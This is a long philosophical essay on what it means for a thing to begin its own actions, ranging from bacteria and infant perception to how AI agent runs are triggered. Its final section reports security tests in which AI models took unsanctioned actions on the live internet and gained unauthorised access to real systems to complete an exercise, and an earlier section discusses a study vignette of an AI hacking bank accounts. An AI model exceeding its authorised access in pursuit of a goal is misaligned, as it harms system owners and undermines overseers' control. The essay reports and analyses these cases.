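A living cell consists of chemical processes that keep one another going, including the ones that build its membrane, and any of them would run down if it were cut off from the rest. This makes the cell a unit regardless of how anyone groups things, whereas a desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. It also gives the cell a norm, because some conditions and activities keep the network going and others let it fall apart. A planet has no such norm, since it cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

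Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell with water passing through its membrane by osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes | No |
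| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The person with the tremor is an important case because her movements have an internal source but are not actions. The self-propelling platinum-coated spheres do not act either, but this is because they do not produce or repair themselves.

Asymmetry is the hardest condition to state exactly. Barandiaran and colleagues consider saying that the agent supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and controls its path with very small movements. They also consider measuring whether changes in the system statistically predict changes in its surroundings. But a woman diving off a cliff and a woman falling off it move in much the same way for nearly the whole descent, and only one of them is doing something. They settle on modulation, which they write as follows, in slightly simplified form:

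dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its surroundings. The first two equations are symmetrical, because each state affects how the other changes. The asymmetry comes from the third, in which the system alone changes p, one of the conditions that govern how the two affect each other. While the diver stands on the cliff, the ground holds her up. She changes this condition by jumping, and gravity makes her fall. The third equation applies only at certain times, so an agent does not have to be in control throughout.

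Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the person building the model often decides whether something counts as a condition like p or as part of the ordinary interaction. This is a serious problem for them because they had insisted that an agent's identity must not depend on an observer. They suggest linking asymmetry more closely to norms, so that a change would count as the system's own if the system made it in a way that helped to maintain itself. That might exclude the woman who falls. But their kitten example shows that benefit alone cannot identify the source of a change, since the warmth that benefits the kitten comes from its mother.

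It is also unclear when a system has a norm that it can fail to meet. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting and vaporising the wax that feeds it, and it goes out if this stops, but we would not normally say that it had failed at anything. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that the flame, unlike a bacterium, doesn't regulate its exchange with its surroundings. This seems a real difference, but it means that needing food doesn't give a bacterium a norm unless its behaviour is also sensitive to that need. The researchers say that how a system can be sensitive to its own norms still needs explaining. They are also unsure about reflexes that help an organism but work independently of the rest of it. The Venus flytrap may be an example.

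The definition given by Barandiaran and colleagues does not require life. They say that habits or patterns of brain activity might maintain themselves in a similar way, which leaves open whether a machine could qualify. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) extends the account into a history of agency that runs from self-maintaining protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, to human autonomy. He argues that such systems have a form of causation of their own, in which actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibrium. This claim goes further than the three conditions. A bacterium swimming towards food still obeys every law of chemistry, so its norms can add to those laws but not replace them.

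### Are whole organisms causes?

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, argue that the organism as a whole is a cause. Someone could otherwise accept that a bacterium is an agent by this definition but say that its receptors and motors produce all its behaviour. They list eight criteria for agent causation, which systems can meet to different degrees: a boundary that keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings, persistence, activity from within, integration of its parts, some indeterminacy at the lowest level, higher-level patterns that many arrangements of particles can produce, a history, and norms that apply to the whole. They use these criteria to answer three ways of explaining behaviour without treating the organism as a cause.

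Potter and Mitchell argue that organisms are already active before any stimulus arrives, and that a stimulus adjusts this activity rather than producing it. In human brain scans, for example, a task typically adds only 1 or 2 per cent to the background activity of the areas involved. Their argument is a reply to the objection that an organism's surroundings might be the real cause of its behaviour.

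Some part of an organism, rather than the whole, might be the real cause of its behaviour. In the laboratory, a bacterium's movement towards food looks like a simple chain from receptor to motor, but Potter and Mitchell point out that experimenters get this result by holding the rest of the cell constant. Normally the cell's metabolism, the temperature and the acidity of the fluid all affect what the chain does. The chain therefore depends on other conditions, but it may still be the cause. We say that striking a match lit it, even though the match also had to be dry and surrounded by oxygen.

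Potter and Mitchell answer the objection that the particles might do everything by arguing that quantum theory leaves the next state of a system open, and that many different arrangements of particles can have the same effect. A neuron that gets enough signals within a short period will usually fire whatever their exact timing, so the cause of its firing is that there were enough signals. This is a sensible point about causes, but it also applies to mousetraps. If any mouse over 15 grams springs the trap, the cause is that the mouse was heavy enough, not that it weighed 21.3 grams. The argument does not need indeterminacy either, since it would still work if the trap were completely determined.

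Potter and Mitchell try to use history and norms to distinguish the organism from the trap. A food chemical "means" something good to a bacterium, according to them, because its ancestors survived by swimming towards that chemical. They use Dretske's distinction between the cause that triggers a process and the causes that structured it. The food triggers the longer run, while the survival of the bacterium's ancestors over millions of generations explains why food has that effect. The meaning belongs to the whole bacterium rather than to its receptor, because the whole bacterium survives or dies. In *Free Agents* (2023), Mitchell follows this idea from the first cells to human beings, and argues that as nervous systems became more complex, animals could act for reasons that were increasingly their own.

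This explains well why we describe the bacterium, and not its receptor, as looking for food. But it may not amount to agent causation in Reid's or Chisholm's sense. They thought an agent causes something that no earlier event causes, whereas Potter and Mitchell say that an agent's having an intention, together with the history behind it, "just is agent causation". Davidson could accept nearly all of that. A follower of Reid could object, as with Dretske's bird, that the bacterium did not choose its history. Potter and Mitchell do not claim that it did, and they say agent causation in their sense is not enough for free will.

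### Noise that evolution put to use

A sceptic may say that all this variation is noise, and that natural selection kept it because it was useful. Bacteria are the best case for this view. *Noisy signaling in a bacterial network* (2017), from the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology, reports that chemical reactions in a single cell are noisy, and that the cell's clusters of receptors amplify the noise enough to change its behaviour. Much of the variation depends on an enzyme called CheR, and cells with about four times the usual amount behave far more steadily. Evolution could therefore have produced steadier bacteria quite easily, which suggests that the variation is useful, though it might be a side effect of something else.

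The noise may even help organise the cell's movements. *Fluctuations in Intracellular CheY-P Concentration Coordinate Reversals of Flagellar Motors* describes evidence that random changes in the amount of phosphate-carrying CheY make several motors reverse together. The cell then turns more sharply, so it may explore more widely.

Maye and colleagues reply that a fly's brain controls the variation. They cite an experiment in which inhibiting neurons in one part of the brain made the timing of flies' walking look much more like ordinary randomness. They say that brains do throw dice, but control "when, where and how the dice are thrown".

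Both sides may be right. Noise helped a bacterium's ancestors, but its usefulness does not give the bacterium control over its next tumble. Nor did the bacterium decide to rely on chance, as someone who tosses a coin does. But it can change the odds of tumbling when its situation changes, which gives it a kind of control over the pattern of its tumbles, though not over any particular one.

### If a bacterium can begin an action

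Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist" because it runs for longer when conditions improve and mostly ignores them getting slightly worse. He also jokes that one might call the internal signal that sets its chance of tumbling "happiness". The joke works because nobody supposes that the cell feels pleased. If such a cell can begin an action, the ability to do so does not distinguish things with minds from things without them.

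One response is to accept this. Aristotle thought that animals move themselves, and even the first cells may have had an internal source of movement that served their needs. Locke's billiard ball and a clock would both still lack such a source. Another response is to require more of an agent. Steward requires some kind of subjective point of view, which would probably exclude bacteria and might include flies. This keeps agency connected to minds, but only by making a mind part of the definition, so we could not then discover that only minds are agents.

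It may be better to ask what minds add to the power to begin an action, which simpler organisms already have. A bacterium makes longer runs when it meets more food, and it cannot wait to consider whether the food is worth having. A thirsty patient who remembers her doctor's orders not to drink can wait. This ability to suspend a desire distinguishes her from the bacterium more clearly than her ability to start moving does.

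## How people judge that a thing moves itself

Most people can tell at a glance that a dog is walking along the pavement and that a crisp packet is only blowing along it, even though they can't see the dog's neurons. Psychologists have tried to find out which features of a movement make people see a thing as moving itself. They often use shapes on a screen, which have no inner source of movement, so whatever people see in the shapes must come from the pattern of movement and from the people watching.

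### Triangles that fight

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film about two and a half minutes long in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. They showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, mostly as people. The other woman described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but she eventually called the large triangle "he".

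A second group of 36 women interpreted the movements as the actions of persons, as they had been told to, and agreed closely about what those persons were like. Thirty-five of them described the large triangle with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and half said that two men were fighting over a woman.

The door is the most interesting part of the film for Locke's question. When a triangle opens the door, the film shows only a triangle and a line moving together in contact. Yet viewers always saw the triangle move the door, never the reverse. Heider and Simmel attribute this to the rest of the film, where the door moves only when a shape is touching it, but the shapes often move with nothing touching them. Viewers therefore treat the shapes as "potential origins of movement". Heider and Simmel predicted that if the door had moved independently and the triangle had not, people would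 have seen the door push the triangle.

A third group, of 44 women, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more. In the original film, the large triangle reaches the small one and stops, and the small one then starts to move, which looks like a blow from the large triangle. Played backwards, the same scene looks like a blow from the small one. But a triangle that had pushed the door shut in the original still seemed to move the door in the reversed film, now by pulling it open. People seem to judge where a movement comes from partly by what moved first and partly by what each thing has done at other times.

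### Seeing one thing launch another

The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte studied simpler displays in *The Perception of Causality* (1946). In one, a small square moves until it touches a second square and stops, and the second immediately moves off in the same direction. People usually report that the first square made the second one go, according to Scholl and Tremoulet's *Perceptual causality and animacy* (2000). They see two objects but one motion, which passes from the first to the second. This closely resembles Locke's account of the billiard balls. A short pause at the moment of contact, or a gap between the squares, destroys the impression.

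In another of Michotte's displays, the first object seems to set off the second, which then seems to move by itself. He called this "triggering", and it resembles the snap of the mousetrap. In a third display, a square expands and contracts like a caterpillar, and adults see it as an animal moving itself.

Michotte's results suggest that people see more in a collision than the two successive motions that Hume allowed. But they would not have troubled Hume much, because neither square moves the other. If people can have a vivid impression that one thing moves another when it doesn't, the impression cannot be the perception of a power.

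Michotte also overstated his results by implying that everyone sees the launching at once. Most of his observers seem to have been himself, his colleagues and his students. Later experimenters found that between 65 and 85 per cent of people report it the first time they see the display, and that displays they watched beforehand can change what they report. The effect does not seem to depend much on culture, since Chinese and American observers gave similar reports.

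### A dot that looks alive

The psychologist Stewart tested the idea that an object looks alive when its movement seems to need a hidden source of energy. She showed people films of a single ball moving near some stationary bars. Many of the movements that should have looked alive did so only to some people. Only three kinds consistently looked alive: starting from rest, turning to avoid a collision, and heading straight for a goal. Even starting from rest isn't always enough. Scholl and Tremoulet point out that the first square in a launching display usually doesn't look alive, although nothing visible sets it moving.

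Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman (2000) reduced the display to one white particle on a dark background. It moved in a straight line for 375 milliseconds, then changed speed and direction at the same instant and continued for another 375 milliseconds. This was enough to make it look alive, and the impression was stronger when the turn was sharper or the final speed was higher.

They also replaced the dot with a small rectangle. When the rectangle turned to point the way it was going, it looked as though it was steering, and it seemed more alive than the dot. When it kept its original orientation and slid off at an angle, most people did not see it as alive at all. The dot and the sliding rectangle had exactly the same paths and gains in speed, so people cannot have been judging by the gain in energy alone.

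An object's surroundings also affect whether people think it moves itself. *Motion context and animacy* repeats the finding about the single dot, then adds a stationary rectangle at the point where the dot changes course. Observers then tended not to see the change as intentional, whether or not the dot left in the direction a real collision would have sent it. An apparent outside cause can therefore remove the impression that an object moves itself, even when that cause could not have produced the movement.

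Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, found that people's judgements of whether a thing was alive went together with their judgements of whether it had intentions. They concluded that seeing something as alive may require crediting it with at least a minimal mind. This partly supports Steward's claim that the ordinary concept of an agent includes having a point of view, though it is evidence only about the concept.

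### What infants expect

David Premack, an American psychologist, proposed in 1990 that infants automatically treat an object as intentional when they see it start moving without a push. If so, infants may not need the experience of moving their own limbs to learn what it is to begin a motion, although Locke supposed they did. But infants kick and wave their arms long before anyone tests them, so Locke's account is hard to rule out entirely.

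Infants cannot say what they expect, so experimenters measure how long they look, assuming that they look longer at events they do not expect. In an early experiment by Amanda Woodward and her colleagues, seven-month-olds looked longer when a pillar on wheels started moving before another pillar reached it than when the other pillar hit it. When a man and a woman replaced the pillars, the infants looked for about the same time in both cases. *Knowing who dunnit* (Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey, 2007) cites several studies with the same pattern. Infants expect an inert object to move when, and only when, something touches it, but they do not expect this of a person.

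People differ from pillars in many ways, though. Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009), in *Young Infants' Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, avoided this problem by using the same box throughout. They describe the first of their experiments, with five-month-olds, in a chapter of Hood and Santos's *The Origins of Object Knowledge* (2009):

1. Some infants saw a gloved hand hit a box covered in red felt, and the box moved off. The others saw the box set off while the hand lay still.
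2. In both cases the box went behind a screen and came back, so the infants could not see what had turned it round.
3. The experimenters took the screen away. The box now either reversed when it reached a wall or reversed well before the wall, with nothing touching it.

Infants who had seen a hand hit a box looked longer when the box reversed before reaching a wall than when it reversed after reaching it. Infants who had seen the box start by itself looked about equally at both events. In another experiment, infants were surprised when an inert box stayed still after being hit, but not when a self-propelled box did. They seemed to think that a thing that can start itself can also hold itself still.

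An earlier study by Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues (1994) failed to show that infants expect inert objects to keep to a straight path. Four- and six-month-olds saw a ball roll under a screen and end up in a place it could have reached only by turning 90 degrees. They looked no longer at this than at a ball that had rolled straight. Baillargeon and her colleagues suggest that the two resting places were too close together for infants to notice the difference. This explanation is plausible, and it is why they used a complete reversal in full view, but their later success is therefore not a replication of the same test.

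These experiments suggest that infants credit some objects with a source of energy, but not necessarily with intentions. *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* reports that five-month-olds attribute goals to a box that moves by itself, as Premack would expect. But infants can also attribute a goal to an object they haven't seen start moving by itself. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed nine-month-olds a rectangle that jumped over a barrier on its way to a circle. When the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the rectangle still jumped than if it went straight to the circle. Infants who had first seen the rectangle jump with the barrier off to one side showed no such difference. The first group apparently thought the rectangle was trying to reach the circle by the shortest open route.

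Self-propulsion is only one cue among several. In *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, Kominsky (2022) also lists eyes, faces and body covering.

### Newborns and chicks

A five-month-old has had months to learn that people and pets move by themselves. Newborns have had much less time, and *When shapes are more than shapes*, a 2023 review, cites evidence that they are sensitive to self-propelled motion within a couple of days of birth. Because even two days allow some learning, researchers have also studied domestic chicks, which they can keep in complete darkness from hatching until the test. The review reports that chicks with no visual experience respond to shapes that move by themselves, change speed or point in the direction they are moving.

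Other chick experiments are consistent with this. *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks* found that, on their first day of life, chicks of three breeds preferred to approach an object that changed speed over one that moved steadily. *A spontaneous gravity prior* reports that newly hatched chicks prefer things that move upwards, and suggests that only living things can consistently move against gravity. This is a good rule for a chick in a farmyard, but smoke and bubbles also rise, as do flames, which Aristotle denied were moving themselves.

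Chicks' preference for things that move themselves may be real, but researchers do not yet agree on which features of motion produce it. Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023), in *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, expected chicks to favour an object that kept its body facing the same way relative to its movement, but found no such preference. *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion* notes that experiments on whether chicks prefer faster objects have given opposite results.

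A chick that approaches a moving shape need not judge anything about it. A tendency to approach things that change speed would lead the chick to its mother often enough to be useful, and natural selection could favour that tendency whether or not the chick has any idea of a thing starting its own movement.

### How the cue misleads

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a hidden motor drove the box in both conditions. When the gloved hand hit the box, it also hit a switch beside the box that started the motor. When the box seemed to start by itself, an experimenter had pressed a button under the apparatus. The infants in the first group therefore thought a push had moved the box, when the motor had. Those in the second group could not have known that a person had started it.

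Markson and Spelke, in *Infants' Rapid Learning About Self-Propelled Objects*, showed seven-month-olds one wind-up toy animal moving on its own and another that an experimenter moved by hand. When both toys were still, the infants looked longer at the one that had moved on its own, and they could remember which it was 15 minutes later. They were right about how each toy had moved, but the second was also a wind-up toy and could have moved on its own if someone had wound it.

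Adults have the same difficulty when someone hides the mechanism. A paper clip that starts to slide across a table looks alive until we find the magnet underneath.

The cue can also be absent when somebody is exercising the power to begin. Two people might sit still in a waiting room, one because she isn't thirsty and the other because she is resisting her thirst on her doctor's orders. A film would show no difference between them, though someone who knew their circumstances might guess which one was holding back.

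Neither an onlooker nor the person acting can observe a two-way power or an undetermined origin. People therefore seem to judge that a thing moves itself mostly by signs that its movement has an internal source.

### Who caused it when an AI is involved?

An AI system that works through a computer usually has no body to watch, so people often have to rely on descriptions of what it does. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how such descriptions affect people's judgements. Participants in the UK and the US read about an AI that hacked into hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses.

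The main experiment had three versions, and each participant read only one. In the first, Brown told the AI to get money by hacking the bank. In the second, he asked it to "generate money quickly", and it decided on its own to hack. In the third, he only told it about his political ambitions, and it decided to seek money and to hack. A separate experiment swapped the roles in the first two versions, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

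| What happened | Rating of whoever spoke first | Rating of the hacker |
|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to hack | Brown, 82 | AI, 62 |
| Brown asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | Brown, 51 | AI, 80 |
| Brown mentioned his plans, and the AI chose the goal and the means | Brown, 48 | AI, 78 |
| The AI told Brown to hack | AI, 56 | Brown, 84 |
| The AI told Brown to make money, and he chose to hack | AI, 27 | Brown, 93 |

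Carro and Lagnado think the AI's autonomy explains much of this pattern. When the AI only carried out an order, people treated it more like a link that passed on Brown's influence, much as Locke's ball passes on the motion of the stick. When the AI chose the crime, they treated it as the main cause. People also gave a human more causal responsibility than an AI in the same role.

But the ratings hardly changed between the second version and the third, which gave the AI much more autonomy. People may have been judging who chose the crime rather than how independent the AI was. Only the first version calls Brown "malicious", which may explain part of his high rating there. In a preliminary study of 50 people that used only the case where the AI chose to hack, 20 per cent of the explanations mentioned autonomy and 26 per cent mentioned intention or foresight.

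Other changes to the description also affected the ratings. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, Brown's rating in the second version fell from 51 to 25, although he had made the same request. In another experiment they added a developer who had neglected safety testing or ignored its results. Averaged over the two cases, people rated the developer at 71, the AI at 64 and Brown at 62. So people who see an AI as a cause do not necessarily excuse the humans who built it.

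The evidence is limited because all the experiments used variations on one story about one crime, and people's ratings of a story may differ from what they would decide on a jury. Carro and Lagnado also report recruiting 159 people for the main experiment but analysing groups of 54, 56 and 52, which add up to 162.

Earlier studies give mixed results on how much people blame machines. In research on self-driving cars, people blamed the system more than the human. In a story about farming, they blamed a robot less than a person or a company that made the same decision. One study found that people who attributed more of a mind to an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

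These experiments show what leads people to treat an AI as the source of an outcome, but not whether they are right to. In the second version of the bank story, participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", so they did not have to judge this for themselves. The bank and the AI are also fictional, so the ratings can't be right or wrong about any real system. If investigators of a real hacking found that someone had secretly instructed the AI to do it, people would probably change their ratings, even though they had seen the AI do the same things.

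## What starts the actions of AI systems

Someone investigating a real hack by an AI would have more information than the people who read about Brown and the bank. The program that runs an AI agent can log every input to the model and every output. With that log, an investigator can often trace an action back, step by step, to whatever started it, which nobody can yet do with a brain.

### From a request to an action

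Suppose a woman asks an assistant built on a language model whether she is free on Friday afternoon.

1. The program that runs the assistant combines her question with some standing instructions and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities.
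3. The program picks one token, either at random according to these probabilities or by taking the likeliest. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so the output grows by one token at a time.
4. Some outputs are tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format for a program to do something. Here the model outputs a request for Friday's calendar entries, and the program looks them up.
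5. The program adds the entries to the text, and the model continues from there.
6. The loop runs until it meets a stop condition. The model may produce a final reply or a command to finish, or the run may reach a limit on time or on the number of steps.

The model only produces text, and a separate program responds to that text by carrying out the action, such as opening a calendar. Malebranche thought human action worked in a similar way, with a person's willing to move her arm serving as the occasion for God to move it.

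The formula in step 2 is the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over all the tokens. T is a setting known as the temperature. A low temperature makes likely tokens even likelier, and a high one evens out the chances. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
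|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so programs instead pick the most likely token every time.

Randomness lets the same text lead to different outputs. A single token can change the rest of a reply, since one that starts with "Yes" will usually go on very differently from one that starts with "No". But as in Schurger's simulations of people pressing buttons, the random numbers normally come from a fixed rule, so they vary the output without making it undetermined. Running the system again with the same text, settings and random numbers should produce the same output, although tiny differences in how computer chips round numbers sometimes prevent this.

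After replying, an ordinary language model computes nothing more for the user until the next call. Its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns text into scores, don't change in the meantime. Copies of the model may be answering other people, but they don't continue this conversation. A brain is always active, and on Schurger's account, this activity could drift up to the threshold for a movement while Libet's students sat waiting. A model has no such activity between calls, so something else has to call it.

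### What sets off a run

An AI system commonly starts a run when a user sends a message, a timer goes off, an outside event occurs (such as an email arriving), or another agent hands over part of its own task.

A timer can make an assistant appear to take the initiative. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) opens with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". Each night, ChatGPT did research based on a user's past chats, saved memories and feedback, and in the morning it presented the results on a set of cards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* gives the example of someone who had asked about her urban garden and might then receive advice on which tomatoes to grow. She had not asked about tomatoes that night, but the research ran because of a nightly schedule, not because the model chose the moment. OpenAI later announced that it was retiring Pulse in favour of scheduled tasks, in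 which users ask ChatGPT for something like a daily briefing. The assistant appears to take less initiative here because users set up the schedule themselves, though a timer starts the daily run in both cases.

OpenClaw, a program for running a personal AI assistant, has a timer called a "heartbeat". According to OpenClaw's documentation, the heartbeat runs the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of login, so that the model can raise anything that needs attention without pestering the user. If nothing needs attention, the model should reply with a fixed code. The program removes the code and normally discards the reply if no more than 300 characters are left. Otherwise the user receives an alert. At the default interval the model runs 48 times a day, so a user who gets one alert in a day may not realise that it also ran 47 times without sending her anything.

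Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar timer for another assistant. For example, a user can set it to check every 15 minutes whether software tests have finished. Its makers instruct the assistant to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed, so that an idle run does not generate "busywork".

*GenericAgent* (2026) reports an overnight session triggered by the user's absence for more than 30 minutes. Nobody gave the agent a task after that. It selected its tasks from built-in routines that somebody had written for patrolling and self-improvement. Its policy allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance but ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

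### A reminder nobody asked for

Imagine that a timer calls an assistant every 30 minutes, and that its user is having an operation in the morning. At 8:30 p.m. the model checks her calendar and email, finds nothing new, and outputs the code for silence. At 8:40 the hospital emails her to say that she must drink nothing after midnight. Then, at 9:00:

1. The timer goes off, and the program sends the model its standing instructions, the time and the recent conversation.
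2. The model outputs a request for new emails, and the program adds the hospital's email to the text.
3. The model can now continue with an alert or with the code for silence. Suppose that the alert has a probability of 90 per cent at this point and the code has 10.
4. The program happens to draw the first token of the alert, and the model completes the message: "Remember not to drink anything after midnight."
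5. The program sends the message to her phone, and the run ends. The model computes nothing more for her until 9:30.

Nobody asked for this reminder, so we might say that the assistant began it, depending on what we mean by "begin".

The timer set the model going, as the stick sets Locke's billiard ball moving. The model was computing nothing for her at 8:59, so it was more completely at rest than any living brain could be, but the ball is also at rest until the stick hits it.

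Whether the reminder had an internal source depends partly on where we draw the boundary. The timer is outside the model, but it is inside the assistant if we count the model, the program and the timer as one thing. The assistant is then like the alarm clock that someone wound in the evening. But the timer doesn't fully explain the reminder, because it also went off at 8:30 and no message followed. The hospital's email made the difference between the two runs. The email led to a reminder rather than some other text because of the model's training and the instructions its makers had written. In Dretske's terms, the timer and the email triggered the message, while the training and the instructions structured the process that produced it.

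The assistant also had something like a two-way power. Given the same email, it could have stayed silent, since silence had a 10 per cent chance. Its chance of sending the reminder also depended on what the email said. If the hospital had cancelled the operation, the same reminder would have been much less likely. A polonium nucleus's chance of decaying does not depend on its circumstances in this way. But Locke's liberty also requires a will, and having two possible outputs does not show that the assistant had a will. If we hold everything fixed, including the random number that the program drew, only one output was possible.

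If the random numbers came from a fixed rule, no undetermined event started the message. An engineer could use radioactive decay to generate them instead. On the usual readings of quantum theory, nothing at 8:59 would then have determined that a reminder would follow. The patient would notice no difference, and the assistant would have no more control over its messages than before.

### Agents with nothing to do

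The reminder still depended on an instruction to raise anything important. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tried to remove the task altogether. He told six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model could save notes and message a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. Whenever a model finished a response, the program immediately ran it again with its earlier output included in the input. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles each time, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

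In seven runs (all those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and one of xAI's Grok 4), the model produced a project of its own. In one run, o3 chose ant colonies as its subject and designed an algorithm that marks bad routes with "negative pheromones". It wrote a program to test the algorithm. It could not run code, so it worked through the program in text and found four bugs. In four other runs, the models experimented on themselves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its notes about itself. In the remaining seven runs, including all three of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the model mostly philosophized about its own nature. In one, it discussed the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after sailors have replaced every plank.

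The prompt may have helped start these projects, even though it did not mention ants or ships. It described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore. It also mentioned that the model existed in cycles and wrote private notes to itself, which may have encouraged the philosophy. The model could not stop, because the program ran it again whatever it produced. Szeider thinks the patterns probably come from the models' training and design rather than real self-awareness.

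Grok 4 ran at a temperature of zero, but its three runs followed three different patterns. Perhaps the operator's replies differed, or small rounding differences grew over ten cycles. In either case, a minor difference may have determined whether a run was about engineering or philosophy.

The models' own accounts of what prompted their actions are weak evidence. After its failed prediction, Gemini's output described "a strong internal pull" to consult its notes first. Szeider also had all six models rate how much experience the runs showed, from 1 to 10, and the same run could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another.

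In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found much less initiative. They gave ten models, most of them smaller than Szeider's, folders of invented public-service records, such as staffing tables for hospital wards. The records contained problems an agent could work on, such as overdue reviews and missing data. Nothing in the folders changed unless the agent changed it, and no messages or timers interrupted a run, so an agent could not have been reacting to something that had just arrived. Kozachek and Srivastava could therefore attribute what happened to the model and the prompt.

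Three of the prompts left the agent to choose what to do: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." Agents opened the records in 97 per cent of the 1,800 runs with these prompts, but only 19 per cent of runs produced a piece of work or a self-chosen task. In 80 per cent, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the limit on steps or time. Many of these agents kept acting without making progress. Mistral Small, for example, repeated the same actions for 50 steps and ended by rereading a file it had read at the first step.

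In 32 per cent of the open-ended runs, the model wrote that it needed an instruction. The agents had no tool for asking anyone, so a run counted as inactive even if the agent would have asked for help. When a fourth prompt requested a summary of the files, 86 per cent of runs produced something, though only half of them opened the records. Pointing the agents to the files without naming a task made little difference to nine of the models. With the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", 19 per cent of their runs produced something, compared with 17 per cent with the open-ended prompts. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Claude Sonnet 4 for this prompt and worked on at least one of the problems in 87 per cent of its runs.

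Every model received the same prompts and files, but their behaviour differed widely. With the open-ended prompts, Google's Gemma 3 12B never produced anything, while Apertus 8B, an open model, produced something in 90 per cent of its runs, although much of this was boilerplate. The models themselves must account for most of this difference. This is some evidence that what an agent does has a source inside the model, even when something else starts the run.

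How a model behaves when left alone evidently depends a great deal on the prompt, the tools and the chance to stop. Both studies used Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's experiment, it wrote about 83,000 characters per run, largely about its own thinking. In Kozachek and Srivastava's, it produced something in about a third of its open-ended runs, typically by reading each file once, writing a single summary and stopping. Most of the models in these studies are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may show more initiative.

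Engineers who want an agent to set its own goals often build in a step that prompts it to do so. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a loop in which the agent sets itself a task and then tries to solve it. But *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that the designers had added task generation as a separate stage. The same paper describes Voyager, an agent that explores the video game Minecraft and gets its goals from a prompt for an "automatic curriculum". In Project Sid, agents generate their own local goals, but designers supply their traits and the aims of their communities. Such a stage works rather like a timer, because it ensures that the agent will produce a goal but doesn't determine which one.

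### Steps that nobody requested

An unprompted run starts without a message from a person. An unrequested step is an action that goes beyond what anyone asked for, and it can occur in a run that a person started. The patient's reminder was an unrequested step in an unprompted run. When a timer makes an assistant check whether some tests have finished, the run is unprompted, but the user requested the check.

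An unprompted run shows that a system can act with nobody present to start it, but so can an alarm clock. An unrequested step is better evidence about the model, because something other than the request had to select it. It does not show that the model set its own goal, since the step may serve a goal that somebody else supplied.

The clearest recent examples come from security tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs:

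| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they were not independent decisions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve by the intended route. According to AISI, the agents took these actions to complete the exercise. Nobody had requested the actions, but people had started the runs and set the goal.

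Anthropic found a similar pattern when it reviewed its own tests. It identified four incidents, involving seven runs, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued any goal beyond the one in their instructions.

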